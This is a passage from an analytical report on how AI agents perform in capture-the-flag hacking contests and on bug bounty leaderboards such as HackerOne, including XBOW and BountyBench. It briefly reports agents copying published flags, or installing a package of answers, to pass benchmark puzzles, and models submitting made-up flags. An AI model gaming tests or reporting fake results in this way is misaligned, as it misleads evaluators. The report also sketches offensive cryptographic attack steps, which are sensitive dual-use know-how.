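A snakeCTF puzzle called Triple Flavor shows what the model could do. A service encrypted messages in three layers, each with its own five-character key. With 36 possible characters, there were about 60 million possible keys per layer, and about 2 × 10²³ combinations of all three. Reworr and colleagues reconstruct GPT-5's attack as follows:

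1. It sent a message that the service padded into two identical blocks. The first layer encrypts identical blocks identically, and the second layer mixes a different string into each. Combining the two results cancels out what the first layer did, so the first key no longer matters.
2. It computed what should be left for every possible second key, and stored the answers in a table.
3. For every possible third key, it undid the third layer of the service's actual reply and looked for the result in the table. A match revealed the second and third keys.
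4. It then tried every possible first key.

This takes about 180 million steps instead of 2 × 10²³. GPT-5 wrote a program that ran in minutes on an ordinary computer, and the whole solution took 24 minutes and two requests. GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve an ASIS puzzle about forging signatures, which 32 teams solved. The median human solution came almost six hours after the puzzle's release, though the fastest took 25 minutes.

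GPT-5 solved only ten puzzles across the three contests but ranked high because most teams solved very few. The paper's claim that GPT-5 beat 93% of "human experts" at ASIS is generous, since its count of 368 teams includes every team that solved at least one puzzle. GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world at ASIS, which may reflect how seriously those teams played that weekend as much as GPT-5's ability.

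RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people given August 2025 chatbots and eight hours struggled with its harder CTF puzzles, but that users without security expertise can now solve all of them with newer models.

### Old puzzles and new ones

Researchers often test agents on puzzles from past contests because these are free and easy to rerun. But the solutions may already be in a model's training data or on the web. To measure the effect of this, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave the same agents old puzzles and new ones. The 180 old puzzles dated from 2017 to 2023 and came from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection. The new ones came from five online jeopardy contests in July and August 2025, while the contests were running. Lee and colleagues call these contests "live", but the puzzles were fixed targets.

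CTFusion, a testing system, connected all the agents to each contest through a single team account. Each agent saw only its own progress, and the system submitted only the first correct flag for each puzzle. The real scoreboard therefore showed one entry instead of six, and the separate ranks in the paper are calculated rather than taken from it.

The researchers combined three models with two existing scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination had up to three attempts per puzzle, at about $3 each. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

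| Model and scaffold | Old puzzles (180) | New puzzles (176) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 35 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 31 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 26 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 23 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 22 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 19 | 9 |
| Average success rate | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every combination did about twice as well or better on the old puzzles as on the new ones. The models may have memorised solutions to the old puzzles, because many write-ups were online before the models' training data ended. The new puzzles may also have been harder. CTFtime gives each contest a weight, based partly on participation and community votes, that is a crude guide to difficulty. The average weight was 40 for the new contests and 32 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

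In one further test, D-CIPHER was told to rely only on its own reasoning and not on anything it had learned about the puzzle, and its success rate on the old set fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because nobody can check whether the model followed the instruction, which may also have discouraged it from using general knowledge that any player would use.

Copying is much easier to prove. When the researchers gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin with a search, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 63 cases of copying a published flag and eight of following a published solution. These cases could account for the whole increase, which comes to about 62 extra solutions across the three models. In one case, the agent installed the NYU CTF Bench software package, which contains all the answers, and printed the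 flag. The agents in the main comparison had no search tool, so this kind of copying does not explain the gap between 14.4% and 6.3%.

Both figures are low partly because of the set-up. The models were already behind the best available in summer 2025, and many attempts ended for practical reasons. On the old puzzles, 45% of failed attempts ran out of money and 30% hung, for example because the agent opened an interactive program and never exited it. In the remaining quarter, the agent gave up. The experiment is better evidence that old puzzles make agents look more capable than they are than of what the best agents could do in 2025.

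### Ranks and the teams that solved nothing

Many people register for a free online contest and never solve a puzzle. Whether a rank counts those teams can change how good a result looks:

| Contest and entrant | Place | Top share of registered teams | Top share of teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, Claude | 297th | 2.8% of 10,460 | 4.5% of 6,533 |
| ASIS qualifier, GPT-5 | 25th | 3.5% of 715 | 6.8% of 368 |
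| AI vs. Humans, CAI | 20th | 5.0% of 403 | 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 859th | 10.6% of 8,129 | 21.5% of 3,994 |
| SekaiCTF, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA | 651st | 29.1% of 2,239 | 61.8% of 1,054 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade Claude Code | 2,496th | 30.7% of 8,129 | 62.5% of 3,994 |
| UIUCTF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with EnIGMA | 642nd | 65.2% of 985 | 100% of 642 |

The SekaiCTF and UIUCTF results in the table come from the CTFusion experiment. At UIUCTF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with EnIGMA placed last among the teams that solved at least one challenge, but ahead of a third of all registered teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five of 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse, which was still enough for a place in the top third.

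The "top 5%" in the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report probably refers to CAI's place in AI vs. Humans, a contest with no defenders. CAI placed in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams, and in the top 13% of the teams that solved at least one puzzle.

Leaving out teams with no solves excludes some that tried hard and failed, and it can hide an agent's failures. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations in the CTFusion experiment solved nothing and received no rank. Claude would likewise be missing from a PlaidCTF ranking that listed only teams with a solve, although it made many attempts.

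## AI-assisted and autonomous teams in capture-the-flag events since late 2025

In the AI vs. Humans contest of March 2025, AI agents competed as a handful of special entries. Within a year, many of the strongest teams in ordinary contests were using them. The puzzles were still fixed targets, but ranks became harder to interpret because a team's place could now reflect its members' skill, the models they used, or how much they spent running those models.

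### NeuroGrid: 120 AI teams and 958 human teams

Hack The Box, which had co-hosted AI vs. Humans, held a much larger contest called NeuroGrid over 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 puzzles in nine fields. Teams entered as either human or AI teams. The AI teams' agents connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 AI teams and 958 human teams attempted at least one puzzle. The table gives the AI teams' results as multiples of the human teams' results.

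| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure by dividing the share of AI teams that solved each puzzle by the share of human teams that did, then averaging the ratios. This stops popular puzzles from dominating, but it gives a lot of weight to puzzles that very few teams solved. For example, if 2 of 120 AI teams and 4 of 958 human teams solve a puzzle, the ratio is 4, and one more AI team would raise it to 6. The many human teams that solved nothing also raise the figure. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, AI teams solved 27% of the set and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

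The AI teams' lead in solve rate shrinks among the best teams partly because a solve rate can't exceed 100%. If 60% of the top human teams solve a puzzle, the AI teams' rate can be at most 1.67 times as high. The top 5% is also a small group. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each side separately, it compared about six AI teams with 48 human ones, so the speed figure of 4.1 depends on very few agents.

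Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32. The human winner came from a much larger group, which was more likely to include an exceptional team. Still, every AI team failed to solve the same three puzzles.

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but the teams chose which side to enter. Someone who has already built a working hacking agent probably knows more about security than the average person who enters an online contest. The prizes may have widened this difference. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), a competitor's account, mentions $50,000 in AI credits for the top three AI teams, which gave serious developers a reason to enter. To isolate the effect of AI, the organisers would have had to assign similar teams to the two sides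 at random. The company's report also does not describe any check that the human teams worked without AI. If some of them used it secretly, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

The AI teams also differed in how much their human members did. Hack The Box describes them all as having a human in the loop. 0ca's agent came fifth among the AI teams with 38 of 45 flags (some puzzles had more than one). 0ca solved nothing by hand, and only started the agents, noticed when they stopped, and prompted them to try something else when they gave up. The developers of CAI, the agent that had placed 20th in AI vs. Humans, report that it came first among the AI teams with 41 flags.

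The published results don't separate closely supervised agents from those left mostly alone, so they can't support Hack The Box's conclusion that combinations of people and AI win "at every tier". The company, which sells the kind of training its report recommends, also treats the ranking groups as career stages, with the top 25% representing mid-career staff, although it ranked teams by score and not by members' experience.

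### BSidesSF: sixteen teams level on points

BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, runs a jeopardy contest of easy to medium difficulty. In 2025, a player from Include Security saw ChatGPT open on almost half the players' screens, but only the winning team came close to solving every puzzle. In 2026, 16 teams solved every puzzle, and each puzzle had at least 25 solves. The player, who came fifth competing alone in 2025, estimates that they would have placed about 75th in 2026 without a language model.

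The player solved almost all of the puzzles with little effort on a $100-a-month subscription. They opened a separate window for each puzzle, told Claude Code to solve it and keep track of progress, and occasionally redirected it. This was still too slow to reach the top ten, whose members had automated the entire process. Their software monitored the contest site for new puzzles, started several agents on each one, and submitted any flag that appeared in the output.

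Veria Labs won and solved all 52 puzzles, according to SourcePulse's *ctf-agent by verialabs*. Include Security explains that Veria Labs' software raced several models against each other on the same puzzle. GPT-5.4-mini finished the easiest ones quickly, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slower but reasoned more deeply. Another model coordinated the agents, passing useful findings between them and prompting any that seemed stuck.

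Sixteen teams tied on points, so solving speed decided their order. Veria Labs' first place therefore shows that it had the fastest software. People built that software, and the company's founders come from highly ranked CTF teams. But more agents and faster processors also increase speed, and a team can buy both.

It can be hard to tell how far an agent worked alone. *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, a team's account of BearcatCTF 2026, reports that three Claude models solved 40 of 44 puzzles and came 20th of 362 teams. The account calls this "unattended autonomous operation" and says that one of the models read the list of puzzles and assigned the work. The same team's website, claw-stack, says that the team assigns each puzzle and the model then plans the attack. If the website is right, people still chose what the agents worked on.

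### Codegate: an agent among finalists

The final of Codegate, a contest in Seoul, was a clearer example of an agent working alone. An "AI hacker" built by the Korean university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum competed on 23 and 24 July 2026 as a guest, ineligible for prizes. *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (Kim, 2026) reports that it finished 18th in the general division. It came second in the junior division, which is for people under 19.

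The general division had 21 entrants, including the agent. Kim, reporting from the hall in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026), says the agent worked without human intervention. CTFtime lists the final as a jeopardy contest, so the agent faced no live opponent.

The agent placed 18th of 21 in the general final, where the human teams were the previous year's champions and the top 19 from the qualifier. The qualifiers for the two divisions had drawn 3,333 people, but the agent entered by invitation and did not have to qualify. Finishing ahead of three such teams could be a better performance than a much higher percentile in an open online contest. The junior result is less impressive than it looks, because the agent's opponents there were teenagers competing individually over 12 hours, half the length of the general final.

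The agent's rank also changed a lot during play. It was 18th after one hour and 7th after four, and it briefly ranked higher than 7th. Its rank mid-contest probably overstated its strength. An organiser told Kim that many teams had solved puzzles but were holding back their answers to check them. The agent may also have run out of puzzles it could solve, as Claude did at the Airbnb contest in 2025, but the published scores aren't detailed enough to tell.

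The human teams may also have used AI. Yoo (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes the win largely to a strategy of combining several AI models. The result is therefore better read as comparing an agent on its own with expert teams that could use agents, and most of those teams did better.

### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box also runs an annual contest for companies' security teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. In 2026, the teams included 93 accounts designated as agents, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The accounts belonged to 54 teams, and 46 of them were active. Teams with an agent account took 17 of the top 25 places and 16 of the next 75.

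This doesn't show that the agents put those teams at the top, because strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. The company doesn't claim otherwise. The agents submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. These figures probably understate the use of AI, because a flag that a player found with a model's help and submitted from a personal account would be counted as human. The ranking measures the combined performance of a company's people and tools, so it can't show how much each contributed.

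Fifteen teams solved the entire set in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve also came earlier, at 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. About four-fifths of that improvement came by 2025, before the jump in agents' abilities that Include Security dates to late 2025 and early 2026. Better agents are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, though earlier chatbots may have helped. The puzzles also changed from year to year.

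### Evidence from logs

Two studies used logs to find out who did the work, which a scoreboard doesn't record. In the campus contest where Tang and colleagues tested autonomous agents, 41 of the 95 human participants took part in a study of how they used an AI assistant. The researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages. Many players had intended to work with the assistant step by step, but as the contest went on, they handed it larger pieces of work, and often whole puzzles.

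Players with more security knowledge gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results. Beginners were more likely to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". However, some people with little or no knowledge of CTFs used the assistant to learn what they were missing, and then solved puzzles they could not otherwise have attempted. Skill with AI also mattered. Some players who knew little about security but had solved many security problems with AI earned competitive scores, while players with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few puzzles.

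Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts, more than the models' reasoning, often limited what the players achieved. They mainly compare the players with the best autonomous agent, which placed second overall. This comparison is not entirely fair to the players, because some of the agent's advantage probably came from its tools. The agents could run commands, see the errors and correct their own work, while players complained of code that didn't work and instructions that were hard to follow under time pressure.

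After the contest, players expected the AI assistant to solve fewer puzzles than they had predicted beforehand, and only 44% still planned to use AI for security work. People who judge AI by a frustrating chat session may therefore underestimate what the same kind of model can do when it runs its own tools.

The other study, *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), describes the language model competition at CSAW, a student-run security event with teams in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. Teams of up to three could direct a model by hand, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two. Entries had to include the team's conversations with the model or the agent's full record of actions. A team earned no points for a puzzle if its record showed the correct flag without the steps leading to it.

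In the 2025 competition, autonomous and combined approaches completed more of the puzzles that required repeated testing and tool use. This fits the campus result, but the teams again chose their own approach. The scoring may have influenced that choice, because it gave up to 25% in bonus credit for autonomous or customised systems with detailed records, even if the systems solved nothing, and weighted creativity (50%) more heavily than puzzles solved (30%). Students who could build a good agent had an incentive to do so, and they may have been the stronger students anyway.

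### Bans and human-only scoreboards

Most contests can't demand a full record from every team, so organisers have tried other rules. KalmarCTF let teams that declared little use of language models appear on a separate "humans only" scoreboard. This scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie (sylvie, 2026, *ritsec 2026*). The approach relies on honesty and would probably work less well with money at stake.

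RITSEC, a university contest where sylvie led puzzle design, tried a strict ban instead. Players could ask a model general questions, such as how a type of attack works, but could not give it the puzzle files. They also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so that a team submitting flags suspiciously fast could not claim to have saved them up.

sylvie designed several puzzles to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time. One of them calculated the flag from towers of exponents, keeping only the remainder after division by 256. Such towers grow quickly. With threes, for example, a tower of three gives about 7.6 trillion, and a tower of four has trillions of digits. But the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every 64 steps, so a solver never needs the full number. A person has to work out what the program is calculating and then think of this shortcut,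 whereas a model tends to recognise it immediately.

Organisers did not disqualify teams for speed alone, but asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. People who had solved a puzzle themselves usually had opinions about it, while many others sent perfectly formatted documents that a model had obviously written. Most disqualified teams were caught because they submitted made-up flags without checking them. Models sometimes produce a plausible but fake flag when they fail to solve a puzzle.

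The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 entrants ranked in CTFtime's world top 50 at the time. Two of the disqualified teams appeared to be run by AI company staff, one at Anthropic and one at the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to sylvie, someone from Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards against a repeat.

The organisers could not enforce the ban reliably. They had time to check only the top of the scoreboard, and sylvie is confident that they missed many other teams that broke the rule. Of about 20 appeals, they upheld one, so they had wrongly disqualified at least one team. Some players broke the rule without telling their teammates. Their detection methods mostly caught careless teams. A team that tested its flags, waited half an hour before submitting them and wrote its own explanations would have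 been much harder to detect. sylvie doubts that the methods will keep working for long and doesn't recommend the policy for most events.

CCC's *Breaking BOTS*, the summary of a conference talk, goes further and says organisers cannot detect this kind of cheating at all. The speakers' agents took under ten minutes, instead of a full day, to solve most of a defensive contest in which players investigate recorded attacks. RITSEC's results show that organisers can sometimes detect such cheating, though they may well be unable to catch a careful team playing online.

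A contest held in one room is easier to supervise. LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, brought ten teams to its campus for a jeopardy final that banned language models (EPFL, 2026). Few contests can gather their teams in one place, because most have hundreds playing from home.

### Harder puzzles and falling points

Organisers can also leave the rules open and write puzzles that are hard for models. Players from the team Organizers told Include Security that puzzles with little relevant training data are the most obvious choice, but that many of these depend on guesswork, which people dislike. Puzzles about attacking symmetric ciphers, which use one key to encrypt and decrypt, held up better because fewer solutions to them are online. Puzzle writers also have to anticipate the next model. At hxp, one of the harder contests, models could apparently solve the cryptography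 puzzles by themselves as early as December 2025.

Many contests, including BSidesSF and Codegate, also lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it. Suppose a contest has 20 puzzles, each starting at 500 points and falling to as little as 50. If agents solve 18 of them for almost every team, those 18 end up worth 50 points each, or 900 in total. If only three teams solve the other two, those are still worth 450 each, which is also 900 in total, and they decide the winner.

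This works only while there are some puzzles the agents can't solve. If a new model solves the last two, their value also falls to 50 points each, and every team with a good agent finishes with 1,000 points. The organisers then have to rank those teams by speed, as happened at BSidesSF.

Other organisers have made agents part of the contest. ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) says the student contest iCTF introduced "agentic challenges" in March. CSAW runs a separate competition for autonomous agents only, scored solely on solved puzzles. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) says entrants can be disqualified if their model's training data contained the answers.

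In a Korean government contest that held its awards ceremony on 2 December 2026, the 40 finalist teams received a hidden task to design and build agents that could analyse and solve security problems on their own. The final used four models developed in Korea, according to Ahn's *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (2026). A team from the security company AhnLab won overall. Ahn doesn't give separate scores for the agents, so the result measures the teams that built and used them.

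### Whether an open scoreboard still measures human skill

After the qualifier of DiceGang's 2026 contest, sylvie's friends agreed almost unanimously that a team could not place well without handing puzzles to a model. This takes away much of the point for people who play to challenge themselves and learn. Include Security argues that contests at the level of BSidesSF now reward the best infrastructure more than the ability to solve puzzles.

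Hack The Box takes the opposite view, that AI mostly speeds up people who already know what they are doing, because someone still has to choose an approach, question weak answers and decide whether a result is valid. The company's own contests are poor evidence for this, because they don't separate what people contributed from what agents did. The chat logs collected by Tang and colleagues are better evidence, since players with more security knowledge got more out of the same assistant. But an autonomous agent also scored highly in that contest with nobody directing it, which counts against the company's view.

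Both views can be right about different contests. At BSidesSF, people contributed little to the solving itself, at least on the leading teams. At Codegate, 17 of the 20 human teams finished ahead of an agent working alone, so their members probably added something the agent lacked. How much they added is uncertain, because some of those teams may have had better models or software than KAIST. Organisers could get a better estimate by running the strongest available agent unattended in every contest and publishing its score for teams to compare with their own.

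## AI agents on bug bounty leaderboards

Bug bounty platforms also rank people and AI agents together, but the flaws are in products that companies run, and the companies decide which reports count. In June 2025, XBOW, an AI system from a start-up of the same name, reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. TechSpot described this as an AI outpacing thousands of human hackers. XBOW did earn more points than they did, so what the result means depends on how HackerOne awards points.

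### How reports become a rank

After a researcher submits a report, staff at the platform or the company try to reproduce the flaw, a step called triage. A confirmed report is "triaged" until the company fixes the flaw, and then "resolved". Both statuses count as accepted. The company can also mark a report as a duplicate, as informative (true but not worth acting on) or as not applicable.

HackerOne gives every accepted report the same 7 points, so severity affects the score only through the size of the bounty. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the programme's average adds a maximum of 50 points, and a bounty more than one standard deviation below the average adds a minimum of 10. Until a programme has paid ten bounties, every bounty adds 10 points.

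Suppose one researcher sends 47 reports about mostly minor flaws in a quarter, and another sends eight about severe ones:

| | 47 mostly minor reports | 8 severe reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 × 7 = 210 | 8 × 7 = 56 |
| Bounties | 30 × 10 = 300 | 8 × 50 = 400 |
| Duplicates | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 |
| Informative | 10 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 × −5 = −10 | 0 |
| **Reputation** | **510** | **456** |

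The first researcher ranks higher, although more than a third of their reports were of no use. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges that the points could favour quantity over quality, and introduces two averages to correct for this. Signal is the average number of points per report, excluding bounties, duplicates and reports the researcher withdrew. Impact is the average number of points per bounty. The first researcher has a signal of 4.8 and an impact of 10, while the second has the maximum for both, 7 and 50.

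These averages affect the order only on some leaderboards. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies reputation by the researcher's percentiles for signal and impact. If the first researcher is at the 60th percentile for signal and the 30th for impact, the score is 510 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 92. If the second is at the 95th for both, the score is about 412. The country rankings, including the one XBOW topped, use reputation alone.

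Other platforms award more points for more severe flaws. HackenProof's *Points Guide* lists 10 points for a resolved low-severity flaw and 100 for a critical one, plus a separate score for bounties.

### How XBOW reached first place

XBOW's developers first tried their system on bug bounties in late 2024. HackerOne co-founder Prins quotes them in *Welcome, Hackbots* saying that 65 reports, 20 of them critical, had put it 11th in the US. The company then scaled up. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes a system that looked for flaws in live websites from the outside, without source code.

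XBOW first had to choose where to look, since HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets. It used language models to read each programme's rules, with some manual correction, but one programme that did not allow automatic scanners still removed it. The software then scored websites on features such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and whether there was a firewall. It also compared the text and screenshots of sites to group near-identical copies and avoid testing the same site repeatedly.

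Language models often report flaws that do not exist, so XBOW checked each finding with a separate automatic "validator". For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in its own browser and checked whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, argues for checks like this that do not rely on a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW says some of its validators did use a language model.

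XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission. HackerOne's February 2025 rules required this review for all "hackbots", its name for AI hacking tools, and required a human expert to confirm each flaw. XBOW calls its findings fully automated, but that could apply only to the search. The company does not say how many findings the team rejected, so its published results cannot show how accurate the system was by itself.

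XBOW sent nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Companies had accepted 433 reports, about 49% of those they had judged. XBOW also claims in its own post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with these numbers.

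Waisman announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (18 August 2025) that XBOW had also come first in the global ranking for the second quarter, and that the company would stop trying to top the leaderboard. The company had answered its question about whether an AI could match a human hacker, and wanted to focus on testing customers' software before release.

### Did the ranking show that XBOW was the best?

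Submitting many reports clearly helped XBOW's ranking. Companies assigned severity ratings to 885 of its reports in one 90-day period, or about ten a day, which would be hard for one person to research and write up. TechSpot reports that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% above that of the closest human. But nobody has published that person's report count, so there is no way to tell whether XBOW also led on points per report.

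Of those 885 ratings, 54 were critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were critical or high, which is a respectable share and evidence against the charge that XBOW sent only trivial reports. But companies had accepted fewer than half that many reports from XBOW in total, so the ratings must include duplicates, undecided reports or rejected ones, and the 54 critical ratings are not 54 confirmed critical flaws. The critical share also fell from 31% of the first 65 reports to 6% of these 885, though the 31% figure comes from XBOW's own description.

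Most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which don't pay for reports, so researchers who hunt bugs for a living have little reason to compete there. HackerOne can show rankings with or without these programmes, and neither XBOW nor Prins says which version XBOW topped.

The most common complaint about fairness was that a funded company with a security team and a large computing budget ranked beside individuals. HackerOne accepted this complaint. Its co-founder Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the leaderboard was no longer just a competition of individual minds and had to change.

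The flaws were still real. XBOW found a previously unknown one in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that lets staff connect to their employer's network, and more than 2,000 machines were exposed. Finding a flaw in a company's website is just as useful to that company if the finder also submitted 200 duplicate reports. The record is good evidence that an AI system could find many flaws in live websites in 2025, but much weaker evidence that it was a better hacker than the people ranked below it.

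### Businesses and individuals in 2026

HackerOne split its leaderboard on 5 August 2025, separating individual researchers from what it called AI-powered collectives. It now separates individuals from companies instead. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 11 May, require anyone working for a company to say so and use a labelled account. According to HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, the leaderboard now shows only individuals by default.

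There is no separate category for AI agents. A person running an agent can still be ranked among the individuals, and a company whose staff do everything by hand is ranked with the businesses. Separating the two groups addresses the complaint about companies but does not produce a human-only ranking. BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* reports that 70% of the researchers in HackerOne's 2025 survey already used AI tools, so few researchers might qualify for such a ranking.

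Agents hold top places on the business boards. Two companies have published their results:

| Agent | Place | Reports | Accepted | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, to June 2025 | 1st, US | About 1,060 | 41% | 20% |
| FireCompass, April–June 2026 | 3rd, US businesses, web applications | 150 | 13% | 39% |
| Shinobi, August 2026 | 1st, businesses | Not published | Over 80% | Under 20% |

FireCompass's agent placed third on a leaderboard limited to American businesses testing web applications, which FireCompass (2026) describes as reaching "the world's top three". The agent had 19 accepted reports in a quarter, which suggests there was little competition. FireCompass says the computing cost about $5,000 a month, which comes to about $790 per accepted report, not including the wages of the people who checked the findings.

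The company argues that the agent's real success rate was 51%, because duplicates are genuine flaws that someone else reported first. It blames the duplicates on having one shift of human reviewers a day, which left findings in a queue while rivals filed theirs. This is plausible, but duplicates can also be flaws that the company receiving the report has known about for months, and faster review would not have helped with those.

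Shinobi (2026) also had people verify every report, and mostly submitted flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Good early results brought it invitations to private programmes, where an agent has fewer competitors whose reports it might duplicate. This may partly explain its higher acceptance rate.

The kinds of flaws that AI agents find have changed more than their rankings. In August 2025, HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* said that hackbots did best on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, and that individuals still found most of the high-impact ones. Of the 161 flaws that Shinobi lists by type, only six were cross-site scripting, and the largest group, 62, were missing ownership checks like the one on the bakery's order page. Finding one requires some understanding of who should be able to see what, because the server's reply looks normal. Missing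 ownership checks were also FireCompass's largest category. These are two vendors' own counts, but they suggest that the division of labour HackerOne described between hackbots and individuals lasted about a year.

Better models are only part of the reason. PentesterLab (2026), a training company, concludes from another team's hackbot that most of the work went into the software around the model, which handles tasks such as keeping it logged in, choosing targets and checking its findings.

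### The flood of reports

A person with a chatbot can write a convincing bug report in a minute, but the recipient may need hours to confirm that the flaw does not exist. In May 2025, Stenberg, the founder of the download tool curl, began banning anyone whose report the project judged to be AI slop, and said the project had yet to receive a single valid report made with AI help. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that the share of curl's reports that were valid fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, so maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven.

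In early 2026, curl stopped paying bounties. The number of reports did not fall, but by then many of them were good. Stenberg described spending hours a day on real bugs. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) notes that the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman saw the same change. Better models are a more likely explanation than the loss of bounties driving away people who were guessing, since Linux saw the improvement too.

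Good reports also take time to check, and there are now far more of them. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by HackerOne's head of operations, dates the start of the surge to February 2026, when more capable models and tools came out. The third quarter was the busiest on record, with 2.3 times as many reports as a year earlier. Programmes that include open-source code had some of the highest volumes and more duplicates, because many researchers ran similar tools on the same files.

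Programmes have tried several remedies:

- **Shutting out people without a record.** Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, began requiring a signal of at least 1.0, as Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains. This is a low bar. Someone with two accepted reports and two invalid ones averages exactly 1.0. But newcomers have no signal at all, and since 19 February they have had to contact the team another way.
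- **Demanding proof.** GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, welcomes AI-assisted research but expects the sender to have reproduced the flaw and to include a working demonstration.
- **Pausing payments or closing channels.** *MobileCybench* (2026) reports that some programmes stopped paying, and that the platform Bugcrowd added rules for AI-written reports.
- **Punishing repeat offenders.** According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an outside review of the platform's rules, HackerOne gives a final warning for a first misuse of AI, a 12-month suspension for a second and a permanent ban for a third.

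Requiring bug reporters to submit a program that reproduces the bug helps less than it might, because a model can write that program too. *Copilot or Culprit?* found that maintainers rejected 24% of such programs when they were AI-generated, compared with 5% of others.

HackerOne now verifies the identity of anyone who reports to a paying programme, and its own agents process close to half of all reports, closing obvious spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. If a researcher objects, a human reviews the decision. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as people on these simple decisions but gives no error rates, and a wrongly closed report may go unnoticed if a discouraged newcomer doesn't object. The platform processed about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier, so it has roughly kept pace with the increase in submissions.

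### Real targets that do not fight back

The contest is one-sided on HackerOne, which Waisman called a "live-fire range". Owners repair flaws after a report, but normally nobody changes the defenses to stop a particular researcher. Success on a leaderboard therefore does not show whether an agent could keep its access after a security team noticed it.

The agent also chooses its targets. If a website proves difficult, the agent can move to any of thousands of others and lose nothing. A high rank therefore shows that an agent finds many flaws across many companies, but it is little evidence of how likely the agent is to break into any particular one.

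Bounty hunting is in one respect harder than criminal hacking, because the agent works under restrictions that a criminal's agent would not have. FireCompass's agent could test only the systems that a programme's rules allowed, had to limit how fast it sent requests, and by default could not change or delete data.

### BountyBench: the same job on a fixed target

To compare agents on the same flaws, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, rebuilt 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. DARPA's second contest had also turned up real flaws, but only as a by-product. Each BountyBench flaw became three tasks:

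1. **Detect.** The agent gets the source code and a running copy of the system, and has to find a flaw and write an attack.
2. **Exploit.** The agent also gets the details of one flaw and has to write a working attack on it.
3. **Patch.** The agent gets the details of the flaw and has to repair it without breaking the system.

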